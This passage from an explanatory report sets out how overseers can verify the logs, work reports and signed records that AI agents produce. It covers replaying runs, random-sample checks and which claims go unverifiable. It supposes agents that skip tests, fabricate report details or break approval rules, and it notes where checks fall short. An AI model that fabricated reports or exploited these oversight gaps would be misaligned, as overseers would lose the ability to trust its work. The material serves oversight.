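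Signed records can also be incomplete. In a case Zhao constructed for teaching, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account, so an auditor can't yet tell whether the agent broke the rule.

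The agent's log shows that somebody clicked to confirm another email in the case in a chat window. That click doesn't bear on the firm's claim, because the firm's policy requires a permission from a separate server, which has none for this email. If the server's records are complete, this one email disproves the claim. Even a genuine permission would not show what the person who gave it understood.

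Deciding whether a record matches a claim can require human judgment. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a proposal for checking research by AI systems, argues that no procedure can decide this in general. In a small trial, its tools proved one reading of an ambiguous claim and refuted another. An author could attach the successful proof and let readers take the claim in the refuted sense.

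A signature doesn't show that the signer is honest. A service could help an agent's operator by signing a receipt for something that never happened. Special hardware can help establish which software produced a record. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) combines such a check with an agent's log, but tests the combination only on a simulated chip. Even unmodified software can record a false statement it is given.

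### Doing the work again

An overseer who has no trustworthy record can sometimes create one by repeating the work. The developer can run the 214 tests to find out whether the code passes now, which is the most important question. Passing results can't show that the agent ran the tests, because it may have skipped them and guessed correctly that they would pass.

Repeating what the agent itself did is harder. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that models on shared servers can give different outputs for the same input even when they always choose the most probable token. Rounding errors depend on the order of calculations, which can change with the number of requests a server handles together. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed repeated its output exactly. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites an experiment in which more than 98% of tokens matched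 when the settings were fixed. But one different token early in a long task can lead an agent to run a different command.

Some systems avoid the problem by saving every response from the model and the tools and reusing those responses to replay the run, as *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes. The replay can show that the rest of the software would turn the saved responses into the recorded result, but not that the model gave those responses.

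Rerunning an agent's saved code can fail to reproduce the original run even when no model is involved. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the agents' saved code from 71 recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. With the documented settings, 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and final score. When the researchers also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched.

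These runs were all genuine, so the mismatches show how often an overseer could wrongly suspect an honest agent. If fabricated records never matched a rerun, they would produce mismatches only about 2.4 times as often as genuine records under the documented settings, but about 24 times as often with the resets. Most of the 29 original mismatches were trivial. In 25 of them, the printed expiry time of a login token differed, and 24 of those runs reached the same final database and score. The other four had matching outputs and scores but different data in the database, which an overseer who compared only the output would have missed.

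A rerun also needs the original data. A web search may return different pages a week later, and a database may have new entries, so the overseer needs a saved copy from the time of the run. Some actions, such as sending a payment, are unsafe to repeat outside a simulation. Reruns can also be slow. In tests by Hu and colleagues, rechecking a saved run took 1.31 milliseconds, while repeating it took 16.88 seconds, nearly 13,000 times as long. A full rerun of an agent's day-long task could take another day.

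### Checking a random sample

When a report has too many details to check, an overseer can check some at random. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the details are false. A randomly chosen detail is true with probability 1 − *f*. In a long report, *k* randomly chosen details are all true with probability (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of finding at least one false detail is therefore:

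P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 10% of the details are false, checking 22 at random gives a chance of 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%, of finding at least one false detail. Reaching 90% takes more checks when false details are rarer.

| Share of details that are false | Checks needed for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

The overseer has to choose which details to check after the author submits the final report. An author who knew the choice in advance could get those 22 details right and invent the rest. Choosing at random works even if the false details are all in one paragraph.

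The formula assumes that checking a false detail always reveals it as false. If checking reveals only half of them, *f* effectively falls from 10% to 5%, and 22 checks give a 68% chance of discovery. Details like the stale cache, which may have left no record, add nothing to that chance.

Random checks are good at finding widespread fabrication but often miss a single important lie. If a report has 40 details and the only false one is the claim that the test suite passed, ten random checks will include that claim only a quarter of the time. The overseer would have to check 36 of the 40 details to have a 90% chance of finding it.

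An overseer should therefore always check the decisive claims and randomly sample the rest. For the test report, the developer should check whether the suite passed, which version of the code the agent tested, and whether the skipped tests covered the repair. Sampling the other details can show whether the agent tends to invent things.

### What an overseer can check

The available checks depend on the kind of artifact.

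| Artifact | What an overseer can check | Against what | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Times, places, payments and meetings | Camera footage, card records, and other witnesses questioned separately | What the witness experienced alone, thought or intended |
| Citation | Whether the work exists, contains the quoted words and supports the claim | Publication databases and the full text | Whether the cited work is itself correct, unless somebody repeats the research |
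| Log | Whether anyone changed it later, and whether it omits or adds events | A hash that another party holds, and a second record of the same events | Events that no independent record covers |
| Work report | Results, counts, versions and changes to files | The execution transcript, the files and a rerun | Causes that left no record, and how the work will perform in untested conditions |
| Reasoning trace | Whether the model wrote it, and whether changing it affects the answer | The provider's records, and experiments on the text and activations | A complete account of how the model reached its answer |

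The provider's records for a reasoning trace may include a signature. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs the reasoning that its Claude models return so its servers can later confirm that Claude wrote it. Other people can't verify the signature independently, and it doesn't show that the reasoning produced the answer.

Many honest authors have no such records. A witness may have paid in cash and met nobody, and a programmer may have run the tests without saving the output. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that forensic tools identified a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support by its invisible watermark. When his office released a genuine photograph a few days later, no tool could prove that it was real.

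Signed photographs don't fully solve this problem. One newsroom's software repeatedly removed the signatures before publication, and many social media platforms remove them too. Some photographers in hostile places choose cameras that don't attach signature data, because somebody could use it to track them. Schellmann and Kshirsagar point out that the most dangerous reporting then looks the least verified.

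How much a missing record should count against an author depends on how often honest authors have one. If 90% of genuine artifacts and 10% of fabricated ones come with a valid record, a fabricated artifact is nine times as likely as a genuine one to lack a record. If the figures are 30% and 5%, it is only about 1.4 times as likely to lack one, although a valid record would still be strong evidence of authenticity. An overseer who rejected everything without a record would then reject 70% of genuine artifacts.

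Overseers of AI agents can often avoid this problem by setting up record-keeping before the work starts. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. But Zhao notes that the law doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The developer can choose those records in advance, for example by having a separate service run the tests and save the code version, the list of skipped tests and the exit code.
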